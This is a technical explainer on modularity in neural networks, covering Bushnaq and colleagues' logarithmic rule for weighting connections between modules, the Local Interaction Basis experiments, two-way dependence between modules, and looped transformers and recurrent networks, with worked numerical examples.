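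In transformers that generate text, the computation at each token position can depend on earlier positions but not on later ones. If we treat the computations at the first ten positions as one part and those at the remaining positions as another, the first part influences the second only through the activations that later positions read using attention. Both parts use the same weights, so they are not modules with separate parameters, but they still offer a way to study how influence can run in the opposite direction during training.

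### Influence in the opposite direction during training

One-way dependence applies to the forward pass of a network with fixed weights. During training, errors in module 2's output can change module 1. Suppose the training loss is (y₁ − t₁)² + (y₂ − t₂)², where t₁ and t₂ are the correct outputs. The gradient for a, which is the rate at which the loss changes as a increases, is

2(y₁ − t₁)bx₁ + 2(y₂ − t₂)wx₁.

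The term with w comes from module 2's error and passes backwards through h. On the inputs 2 and 5, the outputs are 2 and 6. If the correct outputs are 2 and 7, module 1's output is correct, but the gradient for a is still 2 × (−1) × 0.5 × 2 = −2. A gradient step of size 0.01 raises a to 1.02. The gradient for b is zero, so b stays the same and y₁ rises to 2.04, which is no longer correct.

A stop-gradient operation can block this influence without changing the forward pass, because it leaves an activation's value unchanged but prevents gradients from passing back through it. Applying it to h only where h enters module 2 would leave y₂ at 6 and reduce the gradient for a to zero. *Gradient Routing (2024)* uses this operation to control which training data change which parts of a network.

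In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) used a similar block to measure how later positions shape the computation at earlier ones. They call the result myopic training, because each position learns only from its own prediction error. They designed one task so that myopic training should greatly reduce performance. Every position received a random number x. At some positions the correct answer was the current x, and at others it was the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding positions. Calculating sin(10x) as soon as x appears doesn't help with the current answer, but it makes later answers much easier.

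When 30% of positions required the sum, a two-layer transformer reached a normalised loss of 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, which is not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. In the ordinary model, probes detected sin(10x) in the activations after the first layer at the position where x appeared. Training on errors at later positions had led the model to calculate a value that was useless for the current answer.

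The effect was much smaller on ordinary text. For a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture, myopic training raised the loss from 3.28 to 3.40. A version that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. Earlier activations therefore contained most of their useful information even without gradients from later positions, presumably because the same information helped predict the next token. In tests on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, these gradients mattered more in larger models.

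In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger difference in tiny models trained on children's stories, where the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29. The data and models were different, but the boundary between the two parts, set by where gradients are stopped, may also matter. Wu and colleagues stopped gradients before the matrices that compute keys and values, so those matrices could still learn from errors at later positions. Rofin and colleagues stopped gradients after these matrices, so they could not.

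The blocked models learned simple grammatical features about as well as ordinary ones. But they could not learn a task that requires two attention layers in sequence. In this task, the first layer finds which token came before each position, and the second uses this to find every token that followed an "A". The first layer's information is useful only to the second, so without the backward signal, training does not lead the first layer to compute it.

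A researcher can therefore often find out what module 1 computes without studying module 2, but not always why module 1 computes it. Rofin and colleagues give an example from a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represented even squares that had no effect on the next legal moves, although less accurately than squares that did. For the squares with no effect, the training signal from the immediate prediction was indistinguishable from zero, but the signals from later positions and from weights shared between positions were positive. Someone who tried to explain every activation by its use at the current position could not explain why the model represented these squares. Similarly, a researcher who describes module 1 first may have to study module 2 to learn what some of module 1's mediating variables are for.

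## How the number and strength of connections add up

Suppose one mediating variable with a connecting weight of 1 links two modules, while two mediating variables with weights of 0.1 each link another pair. The unweighted constrained loss treats all mediating variables alike, so by that measure the two weak connections appear to take away more freedom. If we add up the weights instead, they appear to take away less, because 0.2 is less than 1. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a rule between these extremes. The result under their rule depends on the loss cutoff, which is the size of behavioural change below which two networks count as the same.

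### The loss cutoff

The learning coefficient describes the limit as the cutoff ε approaches zero, where only exact freedom counts. This is too strict for trained networks. For instance, researchers have found parts of a transformer trained on addition with remainders that make its predictions worse, probably because training stopped before removing them. Bushnaq and colleagues would like two such transformers to count as the same if they differ only in leftovers of this kind. They therefore keep ε at a finite value and define

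λ(ε) = ε × d log V(ε) / dε.

This is the slope of log V against log ε at the chosen cutoff. The effective parameter count is 2λ(ε).

They illustrate the effect of the cutoff with a single parameter w and the loss

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴,

where c is small. The two terms are equal when w = c, and each is then c⁴. At cutoffs far above c⁴, the fourth power determines which settings have low loss, so the count is close to 1/2. At cutoffs far below c⁴, the quadratic term takes over and the count is close to 1. Solving for the exact interval gives

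2λ(ε) = 1/2 + c² / (2√(c⁴ + 4ε)).

If c is 0.1, then c⁴ is 0.0001, and the count changes around that value.

| Cutoff ε | Width of the low-loss interval | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

(The paper prints the threshold as c^(1/4), which would be 0.56 here, and the width at small cutoffs as 2√ε/c². The correct expressions are c⁴ and 2√ε/c.)

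The square root of the cutoff is easier to interpret than the cutoff, because the behavioural loss is a mean squared difference. With ε = 0.0001, a network's outputs can typically change by up to 0.01 before it counts as a different network. Similarly, if a layer's activations along some direction have a typical size below √ε, the next layer's weights on that direction can change considerably without much effect. Each such direction lowers the effective parameter count by the number of neurons in the next layer.

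Nobody has a general method for choosing the cutoff ε. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing it to suit the question. A researcher who has trained several networks on the same task from different random starting points could set ε to the variance between them.

Later work treats the choice of cutoff as a matter of resolution. When researchers estimate a learning coefficient by sampling, the strength of the preference for low loss, β, plays a similar role to the cutoff. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) describes β as a resolution dial. It proves that, under some technical conditions, the estimates cannot distinguish the real distribution of text from a simplified one without its weakest patterns. As β increases, rarer pairs of words begin to affect the estimate. Chen and Murfet note that researchers had hardly studied the effect of β beyond finding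 a setting that worked. *memorization generalization in practice* proposes measuring the coefficient at many settings to learn how efficient a network's circuits are. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) judges whether a network processes two inputs similarly by using the set of parameters that are almost equivalent to the trained ones.

*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of how tolerance affects such a count. It takes the directions in parameter space along which the behavioural loss curves most sharply, and counts how many are needed to recover a network's performance to within a tolerance. In one experiment, small networks learned to imitate a fixed network with ten hidden neurons. Each neuron added to the imitator, with its 21 parameters, raised the count by 10.8 directions until the imitator also had ten hidden neurons,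 and by only 1.7 after that. This slowdown did not appear at tight tolerances. On handwritten digits, the count kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

### From a weight to lost freedom

The rule for connections applies the same cutoff to the mediating variables. From here on, w is again a connecting weight. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that each mediating variable reaches module 2 through a single weight, and derive the rule as follows:

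1. If a change in module 1 shifts a mediating variable v by δ, module 2's output shifts by an amount proportional to wδ. The loss therefore rises in proportion to w²δ².
2. The constrained loss should weight each penalty accordingly: L₁,C = L₁ + sum over i of wᵢ² × (mean squared change in vᵢ).
3. No term is negative, so if the total is below ε, every term is too. The mean squared change in v must therefore be less than ε/w².
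4. A connection of weight w thus acts like a connection of weight 1 with a looser cutoff, ε/w² instead of ε.
5. Suppose a connection of weight 1 removes γ free parameters, which means that it multiplies the volume of low-loss settings by about ε^(γ/2). A connection of weight w multiplies it by (ε/w²)^(γ/2) instead.

Writing the last expression as a power of ε gives the rule:

free parameters removed = γ × (1 − 2 log w / log ε).

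The formula gives zero at w = √ε and a negative value for smaller weights. Connections with these smaller weights also count as zero, because their effect on the output is too small to matter at this cutoff.

If γ is 1, each independent connection divides the volume of low-loss settings by w/√ε, so these factors multiply and their logarithms add.

With ε = 0.0001, the threshold √ε is 0.01. A connection of weight 1 divides the volume by 100, and a connection of weight 0.1 divides it by 10. Two connections of weight 0.1 divide it by 10 × 10 = 100, the same as the strong one. With ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.1 and the weak connections don't reduce the volume, however many there are. With ε below 0.0001, the two weak connections reduce the volume more than the strong one does.

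| Connections | Removed at ε = 0.01 | Removed at ε = 0.0001 | Removed at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of weight 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of weight 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Two of weight 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |

In general, two connections of weights w₁ and w₂ have the same total cost as a single connection of weight w₁w₂/√ε. As ε approaches zero, the cost of every nonzero connection approaches γ, so the rule reduces to counting mediating variables.

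### Checking the rule on a small network

Bushnaq and colleagues give no numerical example, but the two-module network can be extended to provide one. Let module 1 have a second chain like its first, with its own input, hidden activation h′, output and weights a′ and b′. Both h and h′ now feed into module 2, with connecting weights w and w′. If the inputs are independent and their squares average 1, module 1's weighted constrained loss is

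L₁,C = (ab − 1)² + (a′b′ − 1)² + w²(a − 1)² + w′²(a′ − 1)².

Let a and a′ range from 0.5 to 2. The table shows how much the connections reduce the volume of low-loss settings, alongside the reduction the rule predicts.

| Connecting weights | Volume divided by, at ε = 0.01 | Rule | Volume divided by, at ε = 0.0001 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, w′ = 0 | 10.4 | 10 | 104 | 100 |
| w = w′ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1 | 122 | 100 |

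The rule is a good approximation here, although the weak connections still remove some volume at the looser cutoff because the threshold at √ε is gradual. The example is favorable to the rule because each connection restricts a different free direction and both restrictions reduce the volume equally.

### Volume and slope give different answers

The logarithmic rule does not quite match the definition of the effective parameter count as a slope. Suppose q is a free parameter of module 1 between −1 and 1, and a connection adds the penalty w²q². If ε is below w², the low-loss interval has length 2√ε/w, which is proportional to √ε for any w, so the slope gives a count of one whole parameter. If ε is above w², all values of q have low loss, and the slope gives a count of zero.

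By this measure, two connections of weight 0.1 remove two free parameters at ε = 0.0001, while one connection of weight 1 removes one. Bushnaq and colleagues get a gradual rule because they write w as ε^k and hold k constant, so the weight shrinks with the cutoff ε. A trained network's weights don't depend on the cutoff a researcher chooses. The rule therefore makes more sense as a measure of the volume a connection removes, on a logarithmic scale where a connection of weight 1 counts as γ.

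Volume is arguably the better measure for the argument that training favours modules. How strongly a Bayesian learner favours a solution depends on the volume of low-loss settings around it, and not only on how fast that volume shrinks at one loss cutoff. After n examples, the learner's probability is mostly on settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. With a million examples, the cutoff ε is therefore about one millionth, and √ε is about 0.001. One connection of weight 1 would then divide the volume by 1,000, and two of weight 0.1 would divide it by 10,000. As the amount of data grows, many weak connections would reduce the volume by an increasingly larger factor than a few strong ones.

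### What the rule assumes

Bushnaq and colleagues offer the rule as a rough first guess. It mainly assumes that the connections impose independent constraints and that they would all contribute equally to the total if their weights were 1.

Mediating variables that share a signal are not independent. Suppose two mediating variables always change together, and each has a weight of 0.1. Their penalties add up to 0.02 times the squared change, the same as for a single connection of weight 0.14. At ε = 0.0001 they divide the volume by 14, whereas the rule for independent connections gives a factor of 100. Dropout encourages near-copies of neurons, which would therefore make an interface look much wider than it is. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that constraints in real networks are rarely completely independent.

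Connections can remove different numbers of free parameters, even in the original two-module network. There, a connection from the output y₁ removes none, even at weight 1, while a connection from h with a weight of 0.1 removes half a free parameter at ε = 0.0001. A connection from a mediating variable can also remove more than one. In the version where module 1 uses separate weights, a and e, for positive and negative inputs, a connection of weight 1 from h fixes both weights and so removes two free parameters. A connection of weight 0.1 from this h removes as many free parameters as a connection of weight 1 from a simpler mediating variable.

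The assumption of equal cost also makes the choice of units important. Multiplying h by ten and dividing w by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.01, and at ε = 0.0001 the rule no longer counts the connection. Researchers therefore have to put the mediating variables on a common scale before comparing weights.

The rule also inherits the limits of the constrained loss, which holds the connecting weights fixed and ignores compensating changes in module 2.

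### Choosing where to divide a network

If circuits correspond to modules, the rule suggests a way to find them. Divide the network so that the sum of

log(w / √ε)

over the connections between modules is as small as possible, leaving out connections weaker than √ε. Suppose one possible division cuts a single connection of strength 1, and another cuts three connections of strength 0.1. Adding up the strengths favours the second division, 0.3 against 1. With logarithms to base 10 and ε = 0.0001, the first division scores 2 and the second scores 3, so the first is better. At ε = 0.01, the scores are 1 and 0, and the second is better. The same network can therefore have different modules at different cutoffs.

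On its own, the recipe always favours putting the whole network in one module, so it needs a further requirement, such as a fixed number of modules or the Q score's comparison with random connections.

The sum should also have one term for each mediating variable, not one for each edge. Suppose a neuron affects three neurons in another module, each with a weight of 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest combining the weights of such a neuron, which gives 1.5. At ε = 0.0001, the neuron contributes log(150), or about 2.2. Three neurons with one such connection each would contribute 3 × log(50), or about 5.1. A score that has one term per edge gives 5.1 in both cases.

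### The 2024 test

*The Local Interaction Basis* put a version of the recipe into practice by looking for modules in interaction graphs.

The first step is to choose a new set of directions for each layer's activations, called the Local Interaction Basis. The method starts with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. It drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then uses the derivatives of the next layer's features to drop directions that have no effect there, rotate the remaining ones so that they should interact as little as possible, and scale them by importance. Since each layer's directions depend on those of the next layer, the method works backwards from the output.

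The second step measures how strongly each feature affects each feature in the next layer, using a technique called integrated gradients. If F is the function that computes feature i from the features f₁, f₂, … of the layer before, the effect of feature j on one input is

fⱼ × average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂F/∂zⱼ, evaluated at z = αf.

For example, let F = z₁z₂, with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 3. As α rises from 0 to 1, the derivative with respect to z₁ rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so the effect of z₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The effect of z₂ is also 3, and the two effects add up to F's value of 6. Ablation would give each feature an effect of 6, since setting either to zero makes the product zero. The size of an edge is the root mean square of these effects over all inputs, so positive and negative effects don't cancel.

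In the third step, the researchers removed edges, starting with the smallest, until performance dropped below a chosen level. The smallest edge they had to keep, E₀, became the threshold. Each remaining edge E received the weight log(E/E₀), so E₀ corresponds to √ε in the theory. The Leiden algorithm then searched for the grouping with the highest Q score on these weights. They used logarithms to bring the score closer to node-connectivity, but the algorithm still scored edges rather than nodes.

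### Results on small networks

The researchers first trained five transformers, with different random seeds, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Transformers usually learn to do this by converting numbers into waves of a few different frequencies, so a good method should find a separate module for each frequency. In one model, the modules mostly separated the main frequencies (49, 38 and 36). But the researchers had picked this model because it was the simplest of the five, and had adjusted a setting that controls how finely the Leiden algorithm divides a graph. The other models had less clear modules, and the researchers concluded that the method does not find modules reliably.

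The new basis had some advantages over plain PCA on this task. When the researchers inspected the five models by hand, they found about 14 features in the middle layer that seemed to have no effect on later layers with PCA, and three with the new basis. The new basis also needed fewer edges to keep accuracy above 99.9%, across the attention layer in all five models and across the MLP layer in three. But its features were no more likely than PCA features to represent a single frequency.

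The second test used small networks that sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. They had two hidden layers of 60 neurons each and reached about 47% accuracy. With the new basis, roughly 25 edges between each pair of neighbouring layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. That is less than 1% of the 3,600 possible connections between two layers of 60 neurons.

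In each layer, the method also found a single direction that distinguished animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several directions. To test their interpretation of the single direction, the researchers replaced the activation along it with its average for the correct category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports the interpretation. These results show that the interactions were sparse, but sparse interactions do not have to form separate modules. If all 25 edges led to the same few features, there might be no good place to divide the network.

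### Results on language models

In GPT-2 Small, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the connections in a layer, using either PCA or the new basis, before the prediction loss rose by 0.1, which they regard as a fairly large increase. Two layers with 768 features each have about 590,000 possible connections, so keeping just 5% would still leave about 29,000. The new basis needed slightly fewer connections than PCA in some layers, but the results were noisy.

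The first four features in the middle of the model were easy to interpret because they tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others were not. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames starting with H, but this pattern did not explain the texts that activated it moderately. The edges across the attention and MLP layers were too dense to interpret by hand, apart from the influence of position on attention.

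TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, gave somewhat better results. The new basis consistently needed fewer edges than PCA in the model's attention and MLP layers. The researchers had also used more data to compute this basis, so they could not tell whether the smaller model or the larger dataset explained the improvement. They found no evidence of modularity in either language model's graphs.

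This failure is only weak evidence against the logarithmic rule. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and the researchers suspect that this is wrong for language models. If they are right, the graph had the wrong nodes before the program applied any logarithms. The test also scored edges instead of nodes, and none of its reported results compares logarithmic weights with ordinary ones. The partial success on addition with remainders is not clear evidence for the rule either, because ordinary weights might have produced the same modules.

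### Later work

No later study appears to have tested the logarithmic rule directly. A direct test would need to vary the strength and number of known connections and measure how the volume of low-loss settings changes. Matveev and colleagues use similar methods, including the behavioural loss and a finite tolerance, but they count directions for a whole network and do not examine connections between modules. They find that the redundant directions seem to mix parameters from all over the network, so removing single weights or neurons misses much of the redundancy. This is a further reason to doubt that the weight of a single connection is a good measure of how much freedom it removes.

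*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) changes several subnetworks of a toy model at once to see how they interact. When the researchers moved the parameters far along a direction belonging to one subnetwork, predictions changed mainly on inputs that relied on that subnetwork. Larger changes also began to affect other inputs, but much less. The experiment tests whether subnetworks stay separate when their parameters change, but not how the number and strength of their connections combine.

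Research on finding modules has mostly continued with other kinds of edges. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) looks for modules in networks trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. It uses the Q score with ordinary weights, and notes that standard clustering programs have limitations on neural networks. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses the Leiden algorithm on language models, but bases each edge on how often two neurons contribute to the same predictions, so two neurons can have a strong edge without affecting each other. The researchers then ablate each group to test whether the model needs it for predictions on new text, a check the 2024 test did not apply to its modules.

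Bushnaq and several colleagues have since turned to decomposing a network's parameters instead of its activations, beginning with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025).

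## What changes when modules depend on each other

In a feed-forward network, activations never return to an earlier layer, but two modules can still depend on each other because a module can span several layers. Suppose module 1 has neurons in layers 1 and 3, and module 2 has neurons in layer 2. Module 2 can use the output of module 1's neurons in layer 1 to compute a value that module 1's neurons in layer 3 then use. In a graph with one node per neuron, every arrow points to a later layer. Merging each module's neurons into one node creates a loop, because one arrow then runs from module 1 to module 2 and another runs back.

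The smallest version needs three equations, one for each layer:

layer 1, module 1: h = a x₁

layer 2, module 2: g = c x₂ + w h

layer 3, module 1: y₁ = b h + r g.

Let a, b and c be 1, and let the connecting weights w and r be 0.5. On the inputs 2 and 5, h is 2, g is 6 and y₁ is 5. Raising h by 1 raises y₁ by 1.25. Of this increase, 1 comes through module 1 alone and 0.25 comes back through module 2. A researcher who froze module 2 while studying module 1 would miss the 0.25.

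Two-way dependence also removes the convenient order for studying the modules. Simon's procedure can still order the individual equations here (h, then g, then y₁), but module 1's equations contain g and module 2's equation contains h, so neither module is self-contained. Loops like this could be common in language models. The five communities of attention heads that Wang found in GPT-2 Small each span at least eight of the twelve layers, so values could pass between them in both directions, although Wang did not test for this.

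### A second constrained loss

Bushnaq and colleagues discuss two-way dependence only in one footnote. They suggest adding a second constrained loss, L₂,C, for module 2, but give no formula or example. The development that follows is not in their paper.

Let u₁, …, uₖ be the mediating variables through which module 2 affects module 1. Copying the form of module 1's constrained loss gives

L₂,C(θ₂) = L₂(θ₂) + (1/n) × sum over the k mediating variables uⱼ and the n training inputs x of (uⱼ(θ₂*, x) − uⱼ(θ₂, x))².

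When two modules depend on each other, the value of uⱼ may itself depend on module 1, as g depends on h in the three-layer example. To make L₂,C a function of module 2's parameters alone, we calculate module 2's outputs and mediating variables with everything it receives from module 1 held at the original values. We calculate module 1's constrained loss the same way, holding fixed what it receives from module 2. Each module then has to preserve the values it sends, given the values it originally received.

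If both losses are exactly zero, the whole network behaves as before. In a feed-forward network, this follows layer by layer:

1. Layer 1 receives only the network's inputs, so the values that each module sends from layer 1 are unchanged.
2. In layer 2, each module therefore receives the original values from the other module. Given those, its own constrained loss guarantees that it sends the original values too.
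3. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, up to the outputs.

L₁,C depends only on the parameters of module 1, and L₂,C only on those of module 2, so their counts add:

effective parameter count = 2 × (λ of L₁,C + λ of L₂,C).

As with one-way dependence, this is really an upper bound, because it leaves out changes in one module that the other can compensate for.

### Free directions in the running example

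In the two-module example, module 2 adds a multiple of h to its output. Now let module 1 also add a multiple of g to its own:

y₁ = b h + r g, y₂ = d g + w h.

Here g is again c x₂, and r and w stay at 0.5. If the inputs are independent, average zero and have squares that average 1, the two constrained losses are

L₁,C = (ab − 1)² + (a − 1)²

L₂,C = (cd − 1)² + (c − 1)².

Each has a count of 2, so the total is 4, which leaves no freedom in the four weights. On the inputs 2 and 5, the outputs are 4.5 and 6. Doubling a and halving b changes y₂ to 7. Doubling c and halving d was still free when the dependence was one-way, but now it changes y₁ to 7.

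| Dependence | Outputs | Free directions | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | y₁ = bh, y₂ = dg | 2 | 2 |
| One-way | y₁ = bh, y₂ = dg + wh | 1 | 3 |
| Two-way | y₁ = bh + rg, y₂ = dg + wh | 0 | 4 |

The full behavioural loss confirms the last row. It is (ab − 1)² + (cd − 1)² + 0.25(a − 1)² + 0.25(c − 1)², which is zero only when all four weights are 1. (If w and r can vary as well, the count is 4 with or without the connections, so the advantage of separate modules disappears in this example, as it did for one-way dependence.)

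Although these two modules depend on each other, no value passes from one to the other and back. The activation h affects y₂, g affects y₁, and the outputs feed nothing else. The second mediating variable removes the second free direction regardless of which module it comes from. Giving module 1 a second chain and connecting both chains to module 2 would also remove two free directions. The argument from free parameters therefore doesn't predict that training will favor one-way dependence over two-way dependence with the same number of mediating variables. If trained networks do turn out to have mostly one-way dependence between modules, this will need a different explanation.

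The formula can overstate the loss of freedom here too. If each module adds what it receives from the other before its last multiplication, so that y₁ = b(h + rg) and y₂ = d(g + wh), the formula still gives 4. The true count is 3, because the joint rescaling of all four weights again leaves the outputs unchanged.

### Errors that come back

Trained networks rarely preserve anything exactly, so each module may slightly change what it sends. When two modules depend on each other, an error from one can pass to the other and back.

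Suppose each module has a gain of 0.9, meaning it passes on 0.9 of any error it receives. Module 1 makes an error of 0.01. Module 2 turns this into an error of 0.009, which module 1 then turns into 0.0081. If this adds to the original error, the total is 0.0181, or 1.81 times the original. Each further round trip adds 0.81 times what the previous one added. The behavioural loss squares the error, so it grows faster than the error does.

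| Round trips | Error multiplied by | Squared error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 3.78 | 14.3 |
| Endless | 5.26 | 27.7 |

An endless loop multiplies an error in one module by 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. The growth is larger if both modules make errors. When each introduces an error of 0.01 with the same sign, the loop raises both errors to 0.1. To keep the final errors below 0.01, each module would have to keep its own below 0.001, which means a loss cutoff 100 times smaller. At a smaller cutoff, more of the weak directions in the parameters count, so less of the network looks free. This stops mattering only in the limit of ever smaller cutoffs, because multiplying the error by a constant doesn't change how fast the volume of low-loss settings shrinks.

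Feedback can also reduce errors. If one gain is 0.9 and the other is −0.9, the error returns with the opposite sign. The remaining error is 0.19 of the original after one round trip and approaches 0.55 of the original if the round trips continue indefinitely.

A feed-forward network limits the number of round trips an error can make between modules. Each round trip ends at least two layers after it began, so an error that starts in layer 1 of a 12-layer network can return at most five times. The total error is therefore finite, but it can still be large. With a gain of 2 each way, a single round trip adds four times the original error, bringing the total to five times the original.

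The residual stream also lets an error travel by many routes. An error in layer 1 can cross to module 2 in any later layer and return in any layer after that, so 12 layers allow 55 possible round trips. With a gain of 0.1 per crossing, each route returns 1% of the error. If all the routes existed and their effects had the same sign, together they would return 55%. Measuring one connection at a time could easily make the feedback seem negligible.

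### Networks that really loop

A recurrent network feeds activations back into itself at the next time step, so the number of round trips is limited only by how long it runs. George Zames proved in 1966 that two stable systems connected in a loop remain stable if the product of their gains is less than 1. For example, this condition holds when both gains are 0.9 but not when both are 2.

Some recent language models have loops of this kind. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, using the block's output as its next input. Later layers depend on earlier ones within a pass, and earlier layers depend on what later layers computed in the previous pass, so any two layers in the block can affect each other.

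Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether four looped language models settle into a stable pattern when they run for many passes. On mathematics problems, three of them (Huginn-0125, Parcae and a converted version of Llama) quickly approached a state that further passes hardly changed. The fourth, Ouro, was still changing after many more passes than it normally uses. In the models that settled, each layer reached its own fixed point, so the activations and attention patterns repeated on every pass. A researcher can therefore study one cycle to learn what the later passes will do.

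In Parcae and the converted Llama, settling depends partly on how strongly each pass carries the old state forward. The spectral radius of this part of the update is the factor by which it alone would eventually shrink or enlarge a change on each pass. Blayney and colleagues measured values between 0.45 and 0.52 for three ordinary models that other researchers had converted to looping. At 0.5, an endless loop would double a persistent error, since 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. This leaves out the attention and MLP layers, so the full gain may be larger. The analysis does not apply to Huginn-0125 or Ouro, which rescale the residual stream itself, so it cannot explain why Ouro drifts.

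They also varied this factor directly in models with about 140 million parameters, trained with up to 16 passes. With the factor at 0.25, the models remained stable for up to 128 passes. At 1.0, the activations kept growing, the predictions worsened beyond the trained number of passes, and the attention behaviour drifted away from its trained pattern. A description of the modules in such a network that holds for the first 16 passes may therefore fail for the next 16.

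A looped transformer can carry out one step of an algorithm per pass, or several. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) followed the computation pass by pass in small looped transformers trained on a task with known intermediate steps. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node ring in shuffled order, and the model must name the node a given number of steps from a starting node. In models that ran a four-layer block eight times, probes could read the successive nodes in order, roughly one per pass. Models with a two-layer block and 16 passes mostly kept a similar pace and finished early, whereas models with an eight-layer block and four passes took several steps in a single pass.

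To test whether the models used these intermediate results, Sesodia and colleagues copied activations near the answer position from a run with the same ring but a different starting node. In two of three models, copying them after the second pass made the model always give the other run's answer. In the third, copying did not have this effect until after the sixth pass. When the activations came from a run with a different ring, only one of five models continued from the copied node along its own ring, so the activations probably contain more than the current node.

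An ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers applies as many layers as a four-layer block run eight times, but it can learn a different solution. At one learning rate, all five looped models solved the task and none of the five ordinary ones did. At a lower rate, four ordinary models solved it. On four-step problems, probes of one of these four detected no nodes after the starting node until layers 26 to 30, where all of them appeared almost together. Studying a deep network trained on the same task is therefore a poor substitute for studying the looped model.

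The evidence is weaker for large looped models. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, found little sign of readable intermediate steps in Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Their readings depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that probes might have found more, since Lu and colleagues decoded the activations only with the model's own output layers. Huginn's training also used a varying number of passes, which may have kept it from learning to perform particular steps in particular passes.

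A recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, shows two-way influence more clearly. Before every move, it runs three layers three times, and the last layer's output feeds into the first layer on the next run. Each of the network's 96 channels is a grid of activations matching the squares of the board. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) found that 59 of these channels store planned moves. The network extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a plan meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along the path and erase its last steps, so another plan can replace it.

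The ablation sets a channel's stored value to zero but lets the network recompute the channel from the latest observation and the other channels. This separates the loop through time from the computation within a time step. Ablating the 59 planning channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Ablating a random 37 of the planning channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of planning channels explains only part of the difference.

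The strength of the loop also matters in this network, which was trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the plan-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, because long plans no longer faded before they were complete.

### The loop in text generation

Every language model that writes text one token at a time is part of a loop, because each token it chooses enters the first layer at the next position. The last layers cannot affect the first within a single forward pass, but through this loop a module in the last layers can influence one in the first layers on later passes. Two modules with one-way dependence in each pass can therefore depend on each other while the model writes.

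*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) connects this loop with the one inside looped transformers. It proves that a looped model can simulate T steps of chain of thought (written intermediate reasoning) by running its block T times. But the two loops carry very different amounts of information. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one token carries at most 15.6 bits, whereas a looped model of the same width would carry 768 numbers per position from one pass to the next.

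Small errors also behave differently when they have to pass through a token. Suppose the model always chooses the token with the highest score, and the two best tokens score 3.0 and 2.9. An error that raises the second score by 0.05 has no effect on the choice, but an error of 0.2 changes the token, and the rest of the text may then differ completely. A single gain, such as 0.9, therefore doesn't describe well how errors pass through a token.

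The behavioural loss does not capture the generation loop, in which the model reads its own output, because the training text supplies every next token. A change along an exact free direction is still safe on the training text, since it leaves every score the same. But a change that only keeps the loss below the cutoff could make the model choose differently between two tokens with close scores, which would change the text it generates afterward.

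### Ways to handle two-way dependence

One way to remove two-way dependence is to split a module by layer. In the three-layer example, h and y₁ become separate modules. Influence then runs from h to g and from both to y₁, so all the dependence is one-way and the modules have an order again. However, connections inside the old module become part of an interface. If module 1 has 100 neurons in layer 1 and all of them feed its neurons in layer 3, splitting it may create 100 new mediating variables to remove a loop that involved only two. Splitting works best for modules that pass few values between their own layers.

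The AI Safety Camp team ran into a related difficulty in 2022 and did not resolve it. Its measure of information exchange requires setting one part of the network to random values and observing another. If the first part covers layers 1 and 3, setting both layers hides any influence that layer 2 has on layer 3. Setting only layer 1 leaves layer 3 free to respond. Splitting the part by layer would at least make clear which influence each measurement covers, but would require more measurements.

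Merging the modules that depend on each other avoids new interfaces and leaves only one-way dependence between the merged groups. But it loses some of the benefit of having modules. Two modules of 100 units have a total of 9,900 internal pairs of units, while a single module of 200 units has 19,900. Merging could also spread through the whole network. If ten modules of 100 units all affect one another, directly or through other modules, merging them produces one module with all 499,500 pairs. Merging is reasonable for small modules that exchange many values.

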